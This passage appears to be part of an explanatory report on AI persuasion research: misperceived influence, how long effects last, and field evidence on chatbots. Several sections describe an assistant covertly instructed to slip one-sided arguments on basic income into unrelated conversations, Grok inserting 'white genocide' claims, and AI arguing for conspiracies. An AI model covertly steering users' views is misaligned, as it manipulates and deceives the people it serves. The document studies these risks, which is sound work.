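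The failed warnings may also have had a modest effect that the experiment missed. Suppose the 1,097 people were split into four equal groups and their answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The experiment would then probably have detected the effect of a warning that halved the shift, but could easily have missed the effect of one that reduced it by a quarter. Testing both warnings on both tasks, with the same delay between ratings, would help separate these explanations.

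### Misreading what the adviser said

Some people are influenced by something the adviser didn't say. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 304 Americans rated claims before and after reading an AI's response, and marked which side they thought the AI had taken. They misidentified the side in 9.8 percent of cases, even though the question was on the same page as the response. People who were less certain at the start made this mistake more often.

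When people misread the AI's position, they moved against its actual position in 75 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent of the other cases. If Ruth wrongly thinks the chatbot opposes the charge and lowers her support to match, the chatbot has influenced her, but a researcher who looks only at its actual position will count her as resisting. When the researchers instead used the position people thought the AI had taken, the share of moves against it fell from 19.3 to 12.2 percent.

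Some people may have made up their minds first and then read the AI as agreeing with them, so misreading may not have caused all of these moves.

People can also lose track of the advice or of who gave it. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports an experiment in which 1,851 Americans read advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. Only 41 percent could later identify both the advice and its source, which was described as either ChatGPT or a moral adviser. The researchers had planned to analyse only the people who could identify both, to be sure that they had understood what they read. But that plan excludes anyone who was influenced by the advice and then forgot it, so it is a poor way to study unnoticed influence.

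### Misremembering one's earlier view

People may also miss a change because they misremember where they started. PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes* describes a 1973 experiment in which Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their views on busing pupils to integrate schools. About two weeks later, the students discussed the subject in groups that were either all for busing or all against it. In each group, someone working for the researchers argued persuasively for the other side.

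The discussions changed both the students' views and their memories of what they had thought before. Students who had opposed busing remembered being more favourable than they had been, and those who had supported it remembered opposing it. Students who took no part in a discussion remembered their earlier views correctly, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the errors. The students who had changed their minds said the discussion had little effect or confirmed what they already thought.

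*The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory* (Wood, 1982) cites a similar finding by Bem and McConnell (1970). They worked within self-perception theory, which holds that people often infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, as an observer would. Someone who has just written three sentences in favour of standardized testing might conclude that they support it, without recalling what they thought before. Wood suggests this depends on how easily people can retrieve their earlier attitude and the information behind it, so settled views should be easier to remember.

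A person's old attitude can still affect their new one, even if they can't report the old one accurately. Woodyard found in an early experiment that people who started with extreme views ended with different attitudes from people who started neutral.

Jakesch and colleagues' experiment suggests that AI assistants can alter memories in this way. They didn't ask for people's opinions at the start, because they worried that people would stick to their first answer. At the end, they asked people what they had believed before taking part, and found that the assistants had shifted these recollections by 0.14 SD. That is about two thirds of the shift in current opinions if the figure compares each assistant with writing alone, or about a third if it compares the two assistants with each other. In either case, asking people how much they had changed would have missed a substantial part of the effect.

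This also complicates the figures on who noticed the slant, because Jakesch and colleagues used these recollections to decide whose views the assistant shared. Someone the assistant persuaded might remember having agreed with it all along, and would then count among those whose views it shared, only 10 percent of whom reported a slant.

Choice blindness is a more extreme failure, in which people don't notice that someone has swapped their answer for a different one. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a questionnaire that secretly reversed the meaning of some moral statements after people had rated them. When the researchers asked people to explain their answers, 69 percent missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original answer. Asking people to explain a view is therefore a poor way to check whether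 they held it before. An autocomplete suggestion may have a similar effect because it appears in the text as the writer's own words, although the writer chose to accept it.

### Comparing reports of influence with the treatment effect

*Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) found that people asked whether information made them more or less favourable to something often answer with how favourable they are now. Piet likes the congestion charge, so he might say a chatbot made him "more favourable" even if it left his view unchanged or lowered his support. Graham and Coppock propose asking people what they would have answered without the information. In an example from *Counterfactual format*, about a pause in a vaccination programme, people rate their confidence in the vaccines, then say how they would have rated it before the announcement. The average difference estimates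 the announcement's effect. *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrects some details but maintains that questions about change get the direction of an effect wrong far more often than counterfactual questions do.

The better question still requires people to imagine what they would think if they hadn't received the advice. If they remember their past views as too similar to their present ones, they may imagine these views as too similar as well, and so report too little influence.

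Researchers cannot check one person's estimate of how much a chatbot changed their view, because they cannot observe what that person would have answered without it. If Lena rates the charge 75 after talking to the chatbot and says she would otherwise have given it 73, researchers cannot tell whether 73 is right.

For a randomized group, researchers can compare the reports with the treatment effect. Suppose they randomly assign 2,000 residents, half of them drivers, to the adviser or a comparison condition. Everyone rates the charge, and those with the adviser also say how they would have rated it otherwise. The averages are invented:

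| | Drivers | Non-drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating with the adviser | 45 | 71 | 58 |
| Rating these people say they would have given without it | 44 | 68 | 56 |
| Rating in the comparison condition | 35 | 65 | 50 |
| Influence people report | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Treatment effect | 10 | 6 | 8 |

People report 2 points of influence when the adviser's effect is 8. If they judged its influence correctly, the second and third rows would differ only by chance. Drivers report the least influence, although the adviser shifted their views the most.

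Even if the rows matched, individual reports could be wrong, because some people might overstate the influence by as much as others understate it. The comparison also works only for groups that exist before the conversation, such as drivers. Researchers can't use it to find the effect on people who say the adviser didn't influence them, because they don't know which people in the comparison condition would have said the same.

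People's reports of how much an AI influenced them seem to be somewhat informative. Participants in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* rated the AI's influence on each decision from 0 to 100. They reported more influence when checking facts (66.6) than when judging opinions (54.5), and their views also moved further toward the AI's position on facts (15.4 points against 10.9). But how far they moved differed by about 25 points depending on whether they thought the AI agreed with them, while the influence they reported differed by only about 4 points. The two scales measure different things, and people may reasonably count reassurance as influence. Still, someone relying on these reports would have missed most of the difference between cases where the AI seemed to agree and those where it seemed to disagree.

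## How long do the changes last, and do they add up?

Most of the effects described so far were measured from ratings people gave within minutes of the conversation. But a voter may consult a chatbot weeks before an election, and many people consult one every day. Researchers also need to know how much of an effect remains later, and whether repeated conversations make it larger.

### The retention ratio

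The retention ratio is the effect at follow-up divided by the effect straight after the conversation. If an adviser raises support for the congestion charge by 8 points, and 4 of those points remain two months later, the ratio is 0.5. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI and human persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, a ratio of 0.15.

Both effects are estimates, so the ratio is less certain than either. Write I for the immediate effect, F for the effect at follow-up and R for the ratio F ÷ I. If s_I and s_F are the standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in each estimate), the standard error of the ratio is roughly:

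R × √((s_F/F)² + (s_I/I)²)

With I = 8, s_I = 0.7, F = 4 and s_F = 1, the standard error of F/I is 0.13. The 95 percent interval for F/I runs from 0.24 to 0.76, so the effect may have shrunk by anywhere from about a quarter to about three quarters. The formula treats the errors in I and F as independent, but they tend to go in the same direction because the same people answer both times, and this narrows the interval a little.

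If the effects were 2 points and 1 point, with the same standard errors, the ratio would still be 0.5 but the interval would run from about −0.5 to 1.5. The formula also becomes unreliable when the immediate effect is so close to zero, so it's better to report the two effects separately.

### Following up both groups

A follow-up has to include the comparison group. If the adviser's group stays at 58 for two months while favourable news lifts the comparison group from 50 to 56, the effect has shrunk from 8 points to 2.

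Even when both groups are followed up, the comparison can mislead if different kinds of people return in each. In this invented example, each group began with 500 drivers and 500 non-drivers, and the adviser's effect has vanished by the follow-up. In both groups, drivers average 35 and non-drivers average 65.

| | Comparison group | Adviser's group |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who return | 350 | 300 |
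| Non-drivers who return | 350 | 400 |
| Average rating of those who return | 50.0 | 52.1 |

Some drivers found the chatbot annoying and ignored the second invitation. A researcher would find a lasting effect of 2.1 points that doesn't exist, even though exactly 70 percent of each group came back. Equal dropout rates are therefore only weak evidence that dropout hasn't biased the result. Researchers can correct the error by weighting each person who returns by the inverse of their probability of returning. Each driver in the adviser's group then counts as 1 ÷ 0.6 people and each non-driver as 1 ÷ 0.8, which brings the average back to 50. This works only if the researchers recorded whatever made people drop out. They can't have recorded, for example, that someone changed their mind back a month later and lost interest in the study.

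Asking the same question repeatedly can also distort the result. A resident who gave a 58 right after the conversation may remember the number and repeat it ten days later, even if their view has changed. The questions may also prompt people to read about the charge and argue about it at home. That cancels out in the comparison if it moves both groups equally, but repeating an earlier rating preserves any gap the adviser created. Researchers could measure this by letting a random half of each group skip the immediate rating. If the effect at two months is 6 points among people who gave that rating and 4 among those who skipped it, giving the rating accounts for 2 of the 6 points.

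### Two months after the conspiracy conversations

The claim that AI can change minds durably comes largely from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Its first experiment used much the same procedure as *Just the Facts*, with GPT-4 Turbo as the AI and a neutral chat as the comparison. When the AI argued against the conspiracy theory, belief fell by 16.8 points more than it did after the neutral chat. The researchers questioned both groups again after ten days and after two months. In the group the AI argued with, belief changed by an estimated 0.03 points between the end of the conversation and the two-month follow-up (interval −2.24 to 2.31).

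About 16 percent of each group was missing at ten days, and about 32 percent at two months. Among people who had the persuasive conversation, those who left and those who stayed had started with similar beliefs, but those who left may still have been less persuaded or may have changed their minds back. Under the pessimistic assumption that all of them returned to their first rating, and with the effect among the rest still at 16.8 points, the average effect at two months would be 0.68 × 16.8, or about 11 points, for a retention ratio of about two thirds.

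The researchers also asked about theories the AI had not discussed. Belief in the ones people had believed at the start fell by 9.4 points after the persuasive conversation and by 3.3 after the neutral one. Regression to the mean probably explains much of the 3.3, since this analysis left out theories that a person had rated below the midpoint. The difference between the groups was 6.1 points at first and 5.3 at two months, a ratio of 0.88. But the interval around the later figure runs from 2.3 to 8.4 points, so even if the first figure were exact, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.4.

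In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the article. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the team had screened participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added spurious rows to the public dataset. In the corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, the first experiment has 748 people instead of 774, and the conclusion that the effect remained after two months is unchanged. The figures above are from the original article.

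Researchers have replicated the immediate effect several times. *Just the Facts* found it, as did *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), among 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The evidence that the effect lasts is weaker, because only the first of the 2024 experiments had a two-month follow-up, which 529 people completed.

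A later pair of experiments looked for lasting effects on beliefs about new events. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited people who held conspiratorial views about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with an AI lowered belief by about 7 points in each case, compared with a chat about something else. The team later asked the same people about a different event:

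| First conversation | Later event | Difference from the comparison groups at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt on Trump | Second attempt, two months later | About half the odds of believing that only a select few will ever know the truth (odds ratio 0.52, interval 0.31 to 0.84) |
| Killing of Kirk | Attack on a Michigan church, about a month before the end of the follow-up period | Conspiracy belief about the attack 0.5 points lower (interval from 3.3 lower to 2.4 higher) |

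The second follow-up deserves more weight because the team preregistered it. It found no clear effect on beliefs about the church attack. General conspiracy beliefs were 3.3 points lower, but the interval only just excluded zero. Neither result gives a retention ratio, because the researchers measured one belief at first and a different one later. For example, someone may still believe that nobody staged the first attempt on Trump but suspect a plot behind the second.

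The team worried that the second follow-up was too small, so they also planned a "persistence analysis", which predicts people's later beliefs from their ratings before and after the conversation. If people whose belief fell further during the conversation also believe less a month later, some of the change seems to have lasted. Costello and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, because something other than the AI could have affected both ratings.

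Noise alone can produce the same pattern. Suppose nobody's view changes, and any two ratings by the same person correlate at r = 0.8. The second rating would still help predict the third, even after accounting for the first, because two noisy ratings measure a settled view better than one does. Its coefficient would be r ÷ (1 + r), or 0.44, which a researcher could mistake for 44 percent persistence even if the people had not used an adviser.

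### Eighteen weeks after a conversation about kidneys

Sheen's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), tracked attitudes to free trade and legal kidney markets. A GPT-3.5 chatbot used utilitarian arguments (about overall benefit), deontological arguments (about duties and rights), emotional appeals or stories. All four changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes lasted at least a week. At seven weeks, only the stories still had a significant effect. At eighteen weeks, a change remained when Sheen combined the strategies.

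These results may also be consistent with stories and arguments having equally lasting effects. Suppose each of the four strategies still has a true effect of 3 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 1.7. An estimate of exactly 3 would fall short of significance, so a strategy would reach it only if its estimate happened to come out somewhat above the true effect. The average of all four would have a standard error of 0.85 and would be clearly significant. To establish that the effects of stories last longer, a researcher has to test the difference between the strategies directly.

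The thesis's abstract also mentions no comparison group at the follow-ups. News about tariffs could change people's views on free trade over eighteen weeks, and measuring that change would require a group that had not discussed trade with the chatbot. Walter's experiment on support for Ukraine, which still found a gap after a month, did have a comparison group, but its members talked to a chatbot that kept agreeing with them.

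### Why an effect shrinks

An effect could shrink from 8 points to 2 for any of three reasons. People may forget the adviser's arguments, hear good arguments from the other side, or drift back to a settled view that the conversation only briefly disturbed. The reason matters for predicting what happens next, because a reminder could restore a forgotten argument but would do little for someone who has since heard a convincing reply.

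| Possible cause | What researchers could do | What they would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Test recall, and remind a random half of the adviser's arguments | The reminder restores much of the effect |
| Counterarguments | Send opposing arguments to a random half, and record what everyone reads | The effect shrinks mainly among people who meet opposing arguments |
| Return to a settled view | Collect several ratings in the weeks before the conversation | People return to their own earlier average, even if they remember the arguments and have heard no reply |

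Sheen found that people with vivid memories of the conversation had changed their views more, but that accurate memory of the argument made no difference. People may therefore keep an attitude after forgetting the reasons for it, as someone can remember that a film was good without remembering the plot. The link with vividness is harder to interpret, because changing their minds may have made people remember the conversation more vividly.

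Counterarguments can undo an AI's influence. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had an AI argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the person was unsure about. The AI raised belief as well as lowering it, and later corrections from the researchers reversed the increase. Outside an experiment, a person may never see a correction. Differences in exposure to counterarguments may partly explain why conspiracy beliefs stayed low for two months while most of the shift in Hackenburg and colleagues' policy debates disappeared. People regularly hear both sides of a policy debate, but few hear a defence of a conspiracy theory they have just given up. The policy follow-up also came months later, which may explain the difference just as well.

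Knowing when an effect declined is also useful, but that requires several follow-ups. If an effect decays at a constant rate, a ratio of 0.15 after five to ten months means it halves roughly every two to four months. But the ratio would be the same if the effect dropped to 15 percent in the first week and then stopped falling.

### Four weekly conversations

Most people who use chatbots for advice go back to them. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study in which 770 Italian adults talked to an AI once a week for four weeks. Each person kept the same topic (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics) and the same randomly assigned model throughout. After each conversation, participants rated the strength of their initial arguments from 1 to 100 and reported how much the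 conversation had changed their views.

People who were highly convinced of their initial arguments mostly stayed that way. Reported opinion change varied more and was higher among people who trusted AI. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that most people stay anchored to their first opinions even after repeated conversations, but a psychologically susceptible minority changes its views.

The experiment can't establish either point. Everyone talked to an AI, and people first rated their conviction after the first conversation. If that conversation had lowered everyone's conviction by 10 points and the next three had kept it there, the ratings would look stable. People's answers typically changed by about 10 points from week to week, close to what noise alone would produce in the invented residents' ratings (a median of 10.7 points when r = 0.8 and the SD is 25). The finding about susceptibility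 depends on people's own reports of how much they changed, and people can badly misjudge an adviser's influence on them.

The 770 were also a self-selected group. The researchers invited a representative sample of 2,545 people, of whom 814 finished all four conversations. People willing to discuss climate change with a chatbot for a month may be more interested in the subject, or like chatbots more, than other people.

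### Five days of personal advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied advice on relationships, such as how to set boundaries or repair a friendship. The 992 participants talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One random group's chatbot had no information about them, a second group's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third group's received a profile based on a long survey they had filled in beforehand.

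Many of the outcomes concerned the AI, and others concerned what people thought about seeking advice in general:

| Outcome | Change during the study | Effect of personalising the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Views of the chatbot** | | |
| Closeness to it | Rose by 0.15 points per session | None detected |
| Its competence and usefulness | Each rose by 0.14 points per session | None detected |
| **Views about seeking advice and sharing** | | |
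| It is acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | Rose by 0.17 points | Lower final agreement with either kind |
| It is acceptable to tell an AI intimate things | Rose by 0.74 points | None detected |
| Comfort with asking human experts | Fell, except in the survey group | Higher with the survey profile |

The outcomes in the lower half are the closest to changes in users' own views, and the most worrying of them is the drop in comfort with human advice. None of the reported outcomes measured whether people changed their minds about the relationships they had discussed, and a person could feel closer to the chatbot without adopting its opinions about those relationships.

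Akbulut and colleagues attribute the changes over time mainly to repeated exposure. But every group talked to a chatbot, so the study can't show how people would have answered after five days without one. People might rate anything more warmly as they get used to it, or approve more of telling an AI intimate things because they have just spent a week doing so for a study. Dropout was low, at just under 10 percent, and did not differ detectably between the groups. But the analysis covers only people who finished, so it leaves out anyone who quit because they disliked the chatbot, which could make the average rise look steeper.

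### Testing whether conversations add up

Suppose one conversation raises support for the charge by 8 points and half of any effect survives each week. If every conversation adds another 8 points to what remains, the effect straight after n weekly conversations is:

8 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.5)

This gives a shift of 8 points after one conversation, 12 after two and 14 after three, levelling off just below 16. With a retention ratio of 0.9 per week, the limit would be 80 points. Few people start far enough from the end of a 100-point scale to move that much, so later conversations would have to add less. They might also add less because the adviser runs out of new arguments. In the extreme case, each later conversation only brings the shift back up to the original 8 points.

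Simply comparing people who have had eight conversations with people who had one can't distinguish these possibilities, because the frequent users have usually also talked to the adviser more recently. Researchers need to randomize both the number of conversations and their timing. The table gives the effects that they would find straight after the session in week 8:

| Conversations about the charge | If the effects add up | If each conversation only restores the effect |
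|---|---|---|
| One, in week 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One, in week 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One every week | 15.9 | 8 |

In the other weeks, people would chat with the same model about something unrelated, so that everyone spent equal time with it. A comparison group would have only unrelated chats. Akbulut and colleagues describe a trial by Kirk and colleagues that randomly varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users. That trial tests the intensity of contact, and the same approach would work for the number of conversations.

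Measuring the effect several times during the study would show whether it is still growing or has levelled off. To limit the influence of repeated questioning, the researchers could question everyone only at the start and the end, and a different random part of each group every week in between. They would then need to ask again some months later. An effect of 16 points that halves every week falls to 1 point within a month, while one that stays at 5 points would matter far more in an election the following year.

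People asked to have eight demanding conversations would probably drop out more often than people asked to have one, so the researchers should invite everyone to the final survey, including those who stopped after the second week, and pay them separately for it.

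## Do experimental effects predict influence in everyday use?

In nearly all the experiments so far, people discussed a subject with an adviser because researchers had asked them to. Outside a study, someone can use a chatbot every day for a year without ever mentioning that subject. An adviser's influence on its users therefore depends on two quantities:

average influence = share of users who have an influential exchange × average effect on those users

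In an experiment, nearly everyone assigned to discuss a topic with the chatbot does so. If talking about the congestion charge raises support by 8 points, but only 5 percent of a chatbot's users ever discuss it, the average shift across all users is 0.05 × 8, or 0.4 points. This estimate assumes that the 5 percent respond like the people in the experiment. But they chose to bring the charge up, so they may be unusually undecided or unusually committed, and the effect on them could be larger or smaller than 8 points.

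### What it costs to get a conversation

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) starts from the political scientist John Zaller's idea that people must receive a message before they can accept it. Most research on AI persuasion measures only acceptance.

In the first experiment, with 5,198 Americans, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. This raised support for such policies by 0.36 points on a five-point scale compared with an unrelated video, and 0.21 points of the increase remained five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the policy had about the same effect (0.35 points at first and 0.20 after five weeks). In a second experiment on three issues, campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds were at least as persuasive as a newer Claude model.

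Chen and colleagues then tried to recruit people for such conversations through Meta, Facebook's parent company. Of the 8,253 people who saw an ad offering $1 for talking to a chatbot, 73 wrote at least two messages. Including the cost of recruitment, the team estimated that a chatbot would win a vote for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for video ads.

That ranking depends heavily on the assumption that video ads keep only 1 percent of their effect outside a survey, while the chatbot keeps all of its effect. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an ad's effect in a survey would survive in a real campaign. The median guess was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. They used the lowest partly because experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. The second row of the table repeats their calculation with 14 percent for both the ads and the chatbot.

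| Share of the experimental effect that survives | Cost per vote, video ads | Cost per vote, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent for ads, 100 percent for the chatbot | $100 | $48 to $74 |
| 14 percent for both | about $7 | about $340 to $530 |

The experts gave no estimate for chatbots, so 14 percent may be wrong for them. But the comparison depends on a discount that nobody has measured and that can't be worked out from the experiments alone.

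Newer models have become better at getting people to accept a message once they receive it. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on two issues and found that they outperformed campaign ads. A campaign would still have to persuade people to start the conversation, but a company that runs a popular chatbot already has people using it.

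### Eight weeks with a covertly slanted assistant

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Such crude insertions are easy to notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether subtler insertions would change users' minds.

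They built an assistant with web search, voice and image features like those of commercial chatbots, and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks, with small payments for tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for eight weeks:

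| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Argued against the person's view of universal basic income when an opening arose | About autumn |
| Overt | 632 | Unmodified | Argued against the person's view of universal basic income |
| Comparison | 1,106 | Unmodified | About autumn |

Universal basic income means regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The team chose it because few Americans have firm opinions on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. The covert assistant was told to mention it only briefly and where it fitted. For people who were neutral at the start, the direction of persuasion was chosen at random.

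In the final survey, everyone answered three questions about basic income, had the chat, and answered the questions again. The first set of answers shows the covert assistant's effect, and the second shows the overt chat's.

| | Covert assistant, eight weeks | Overt chat, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in SDs (95 percent interval) | 0.034 (just below 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
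| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

A positive number means movement toward the side the assistant argued. Velez and colleagues scored the comparison group's answers in the same direction, so regression to the mean cancels out. In each group, 81 percent answered the final survey. The result for the covert assistant is statistically significant in the team's preregistered one-sided test. A two-sided test would put it right at the usual threshold, so the data are nearly compatible with no effect.

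The team also asked one of the questions in seven weekly surveys. The estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, none was significant, and they did not clearly grow over time. This is weak evidence about whether the effects of covert hints accumulate, because for most of that time few people had heard any.

### How many people heard the argument

The researchers had expected almost everyone in the covert group to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three groups the same two additions, an economics story in the assistant's daily news digest and a set of suggested questions about money. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income, but these conversations made up only about 3.4 percent of the total.

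The 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, an average that includes the 40 percent of the covert group who never saw basic income mentioned. To estimate the effect on people who did hear the argument, researchers divide it by how much assignment raised the chance of hearing it, as they do when a comparison group uses AI anyway. A mention did not always count, since the assistant sometimes named basic income without taking its assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment raised the share who had heard the assigned side by 51 percentage points:

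0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067

Velez and colleagues, working from unrounded figures, report 0.068 SD, with an interval from 0 to 0.136.

The division again assumes that assignment changed views only by exposing people to the assigned side's arguments. If neutral mentions also moved people a little, some of the 0.034 came from people outside the 51 percent, and 0.068 is too high. Dividing by the 60 percent who encountered any mention gives about 0.057, so the error is probably small. The division also assumes that the instruction did not stop anyone from hearing an argument that the unmodified assistant would have given them. This assumption is safe here because fewer than 1 percent of people with the unmodified assistant heard such an argument.

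### Why rarity explains only part of the gap

If every exposed user had moved as far as people did in the overt chat, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 SD, about five times what the team found. Limited exposure roughly halved the effect, and weaker messages reduced it by a further factor of five.

In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, the two models behind the assistant shifted views on basic income more, by 0.56 and 0.82 SD, when they argued openly. But in everyday use, the assistant wrote a median of only 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 when the models argued openly, and those words appeared in answers to questions about other topics.

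Timing also favoured the overt chat, because people rated basic income minutes after it, while the covert group may have last heard about basic income weeks earlier. Among the 24 percent of respondents who had a conversation with a suitable opening in the day before the survey, the covert assistant's average effect was 0.099 SD. The estimate for those who heard the argument was 0.14, still only two fifths of the overt effect. Velez and colleagues warn against reading these figures causally, because people's behaviour during the experiment determined who was in the subgroup. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the hints worked briefly and then faded.

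Some of the 0.36 may also be a demand effect. People rated the overt chat 1.55 SD higher than the chat about autumn on "trying to persuade me", and then answered the same three questions they had answered before the chat. The team cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small. Nobody therefore knows how much of the overt effect lasted.

The covert effect was no larger among people predicted to give the assistant more openings to persuade them, but the effects of repeated conversations may still add up. Velez and colleagues used conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would give. The third with the most predicted openings went on to hear 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest heard 0.78. If each conversation added an equal amount, the covert effect of 0.034 SD would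 come to about 0.03 SD per conversation. The two groups would then differ by only about 0.03 SD, which the experiment was too small to detect.

### The test with social media

During the four weeks of habituation, the team ran a smaller test that falls between the covert and overt conditions. They paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which had undisclosed instructions either to stress the benefits for mental health or to give both sides. The one-sided version moved views 0.17 SD further in favor of social media than the balanced one did. The team measured this while the instructions were still active.

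The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later, between 0.06 and 0.08 in the following weeks, and 0.03 at nine weeks, when it was no longer significant. The retention ratio was about 0.6 after three weeks and 0.2 after nine. The test was not preregistered, but 2,922 people answered the first survey, and the immediate effect was clear.

So an undisclosed slant can noticeably shift people's views on a subject when the conversation is about it. The main experiment found so little effect partly because its assistant had to work the subject into conversations about other things.

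### What users noticed

At the end, people in the covert group agreed slightly more than the comparison group that the assistant was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD) and that it felt biased (0.12 SD). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). Each difference was about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale and only just significant after correcting for multiple tests.

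Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost, since users who notice it might leave. The evidence for this is thin, because neither trust in the assistant nor the number of messages people sent fell detectably. But the researchers paid people to keep using it, which could have hidden a loss of interest.

### Limits in both directions

The experiment's design made persuasion easier than usual. The team picked an issue on which attitudes should be easy to move, paid people for ten conversations a week, and added features that steered them toward economics. On abortion or immigration, people would probably have been more resistant and had far fewer relevant conversations. Abortion came up in 0.04 percent of conversations on the platform and immigration in 0.3 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for everyday questions of money and work.

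Other features of the study made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained and changed only the text that the model received with each conversation. A company could train the model itself to be more persuasive, or have it draw on slanted sources. Four weeks is also a short time to build trust, and participants had read in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive material.

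The restraint is probably the most important of these, because making each hint weak reduced the effect more than making hints rare. A company that argued harder could expect an effect larger than 0.034 SD, but users would be more likely to notice. The experiment is good evidence about cautious insertions into unrelated conversations, but weaker evidence about the full range of things a company might try.

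The participants were also unusual. Fewer than one in 1,500 invited voters ended up in the experiment, and the sample was more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general.

### How often people raise politics

Data from commercial chatbots show how often people themselves start conversations in which a chatbot could influence their views. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) added figures for Election Day. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* used data Anthropic released for April and May.

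| Period in 2026 | Type of conversation | Share of US conversations with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Mainly about politics and public records | about 0.5% |
| Late September | Touches on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Late September | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Late September | Asks whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day | Touches on politics | about 10% |
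| Election Day | About elections or voting | more than 5% |

The definition matters as much as the date, because a conversation about a news story on rents might touch on policy without being mainly about politics. The 0.01 percent figure is very rough, since it represents only about 25 conversations in the sample. The 2024 figures are little help in judging the trend. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* puts election-related activity at just over 1 percent of use in the weeks before that year's vote, but this includes use by businesses that build on Anthropic's models.

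A small share of conversations can still involve many people. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 100 in the ten weeks before an election. If 0.51 percent of all conversations concern elections and every user is equally likely to start one, the chance that this person has at least one such conversation is 1 − 0.9949¹⁰⁰, or about 40 percent. The chance that they ask for a voting recommendation at least once is about 1 percent. But some users ask about politics often and others never do, so the true shares are lower. In an October Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults, 8 percent said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026).

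Timing also matters, because an effect that fades within a month could hardly influence a vote if the conversation took place in September. The effect would not have had time to fade if the person consulted a chatbot on the way to the polls. The share of chatbot conversations that were about elections was about ten times higher on Election Day than in late September.

### People who ask about the question itself

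Robert Siebelink, the California voter who filled out his ballot with Claude's help, asked about the decision he was about to make rather than coming across politics in a conversation about something else. For someone like him, the share in the formula is already 1, and the whole answer concerns the question. We can infer little about such people from the covert effect of 0.034 SD.

The overt chat is closer to everyday use, but in it the AI argued against people's existing opinions on a subject the researchers had chosen, while people who seek advice may have no opinion yet. A reader who commented on Free Systems' analysis suggested that people ask about matters they are unsure of, so the information might change their preferences more than if someone had simply shown it to them. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding in low-profile contests, such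 as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests and cannot rely on a party label, which should make them easier to influence.

Velez and colleagues point out that the people who raise politics with a chatbot are likely to be the most engaged, and engaged people tend to be hard to persuade. Both arguments may be right for different questions, because an engaged voter can have a fixed view of the presidency but no opinion of a candidate for county judge.

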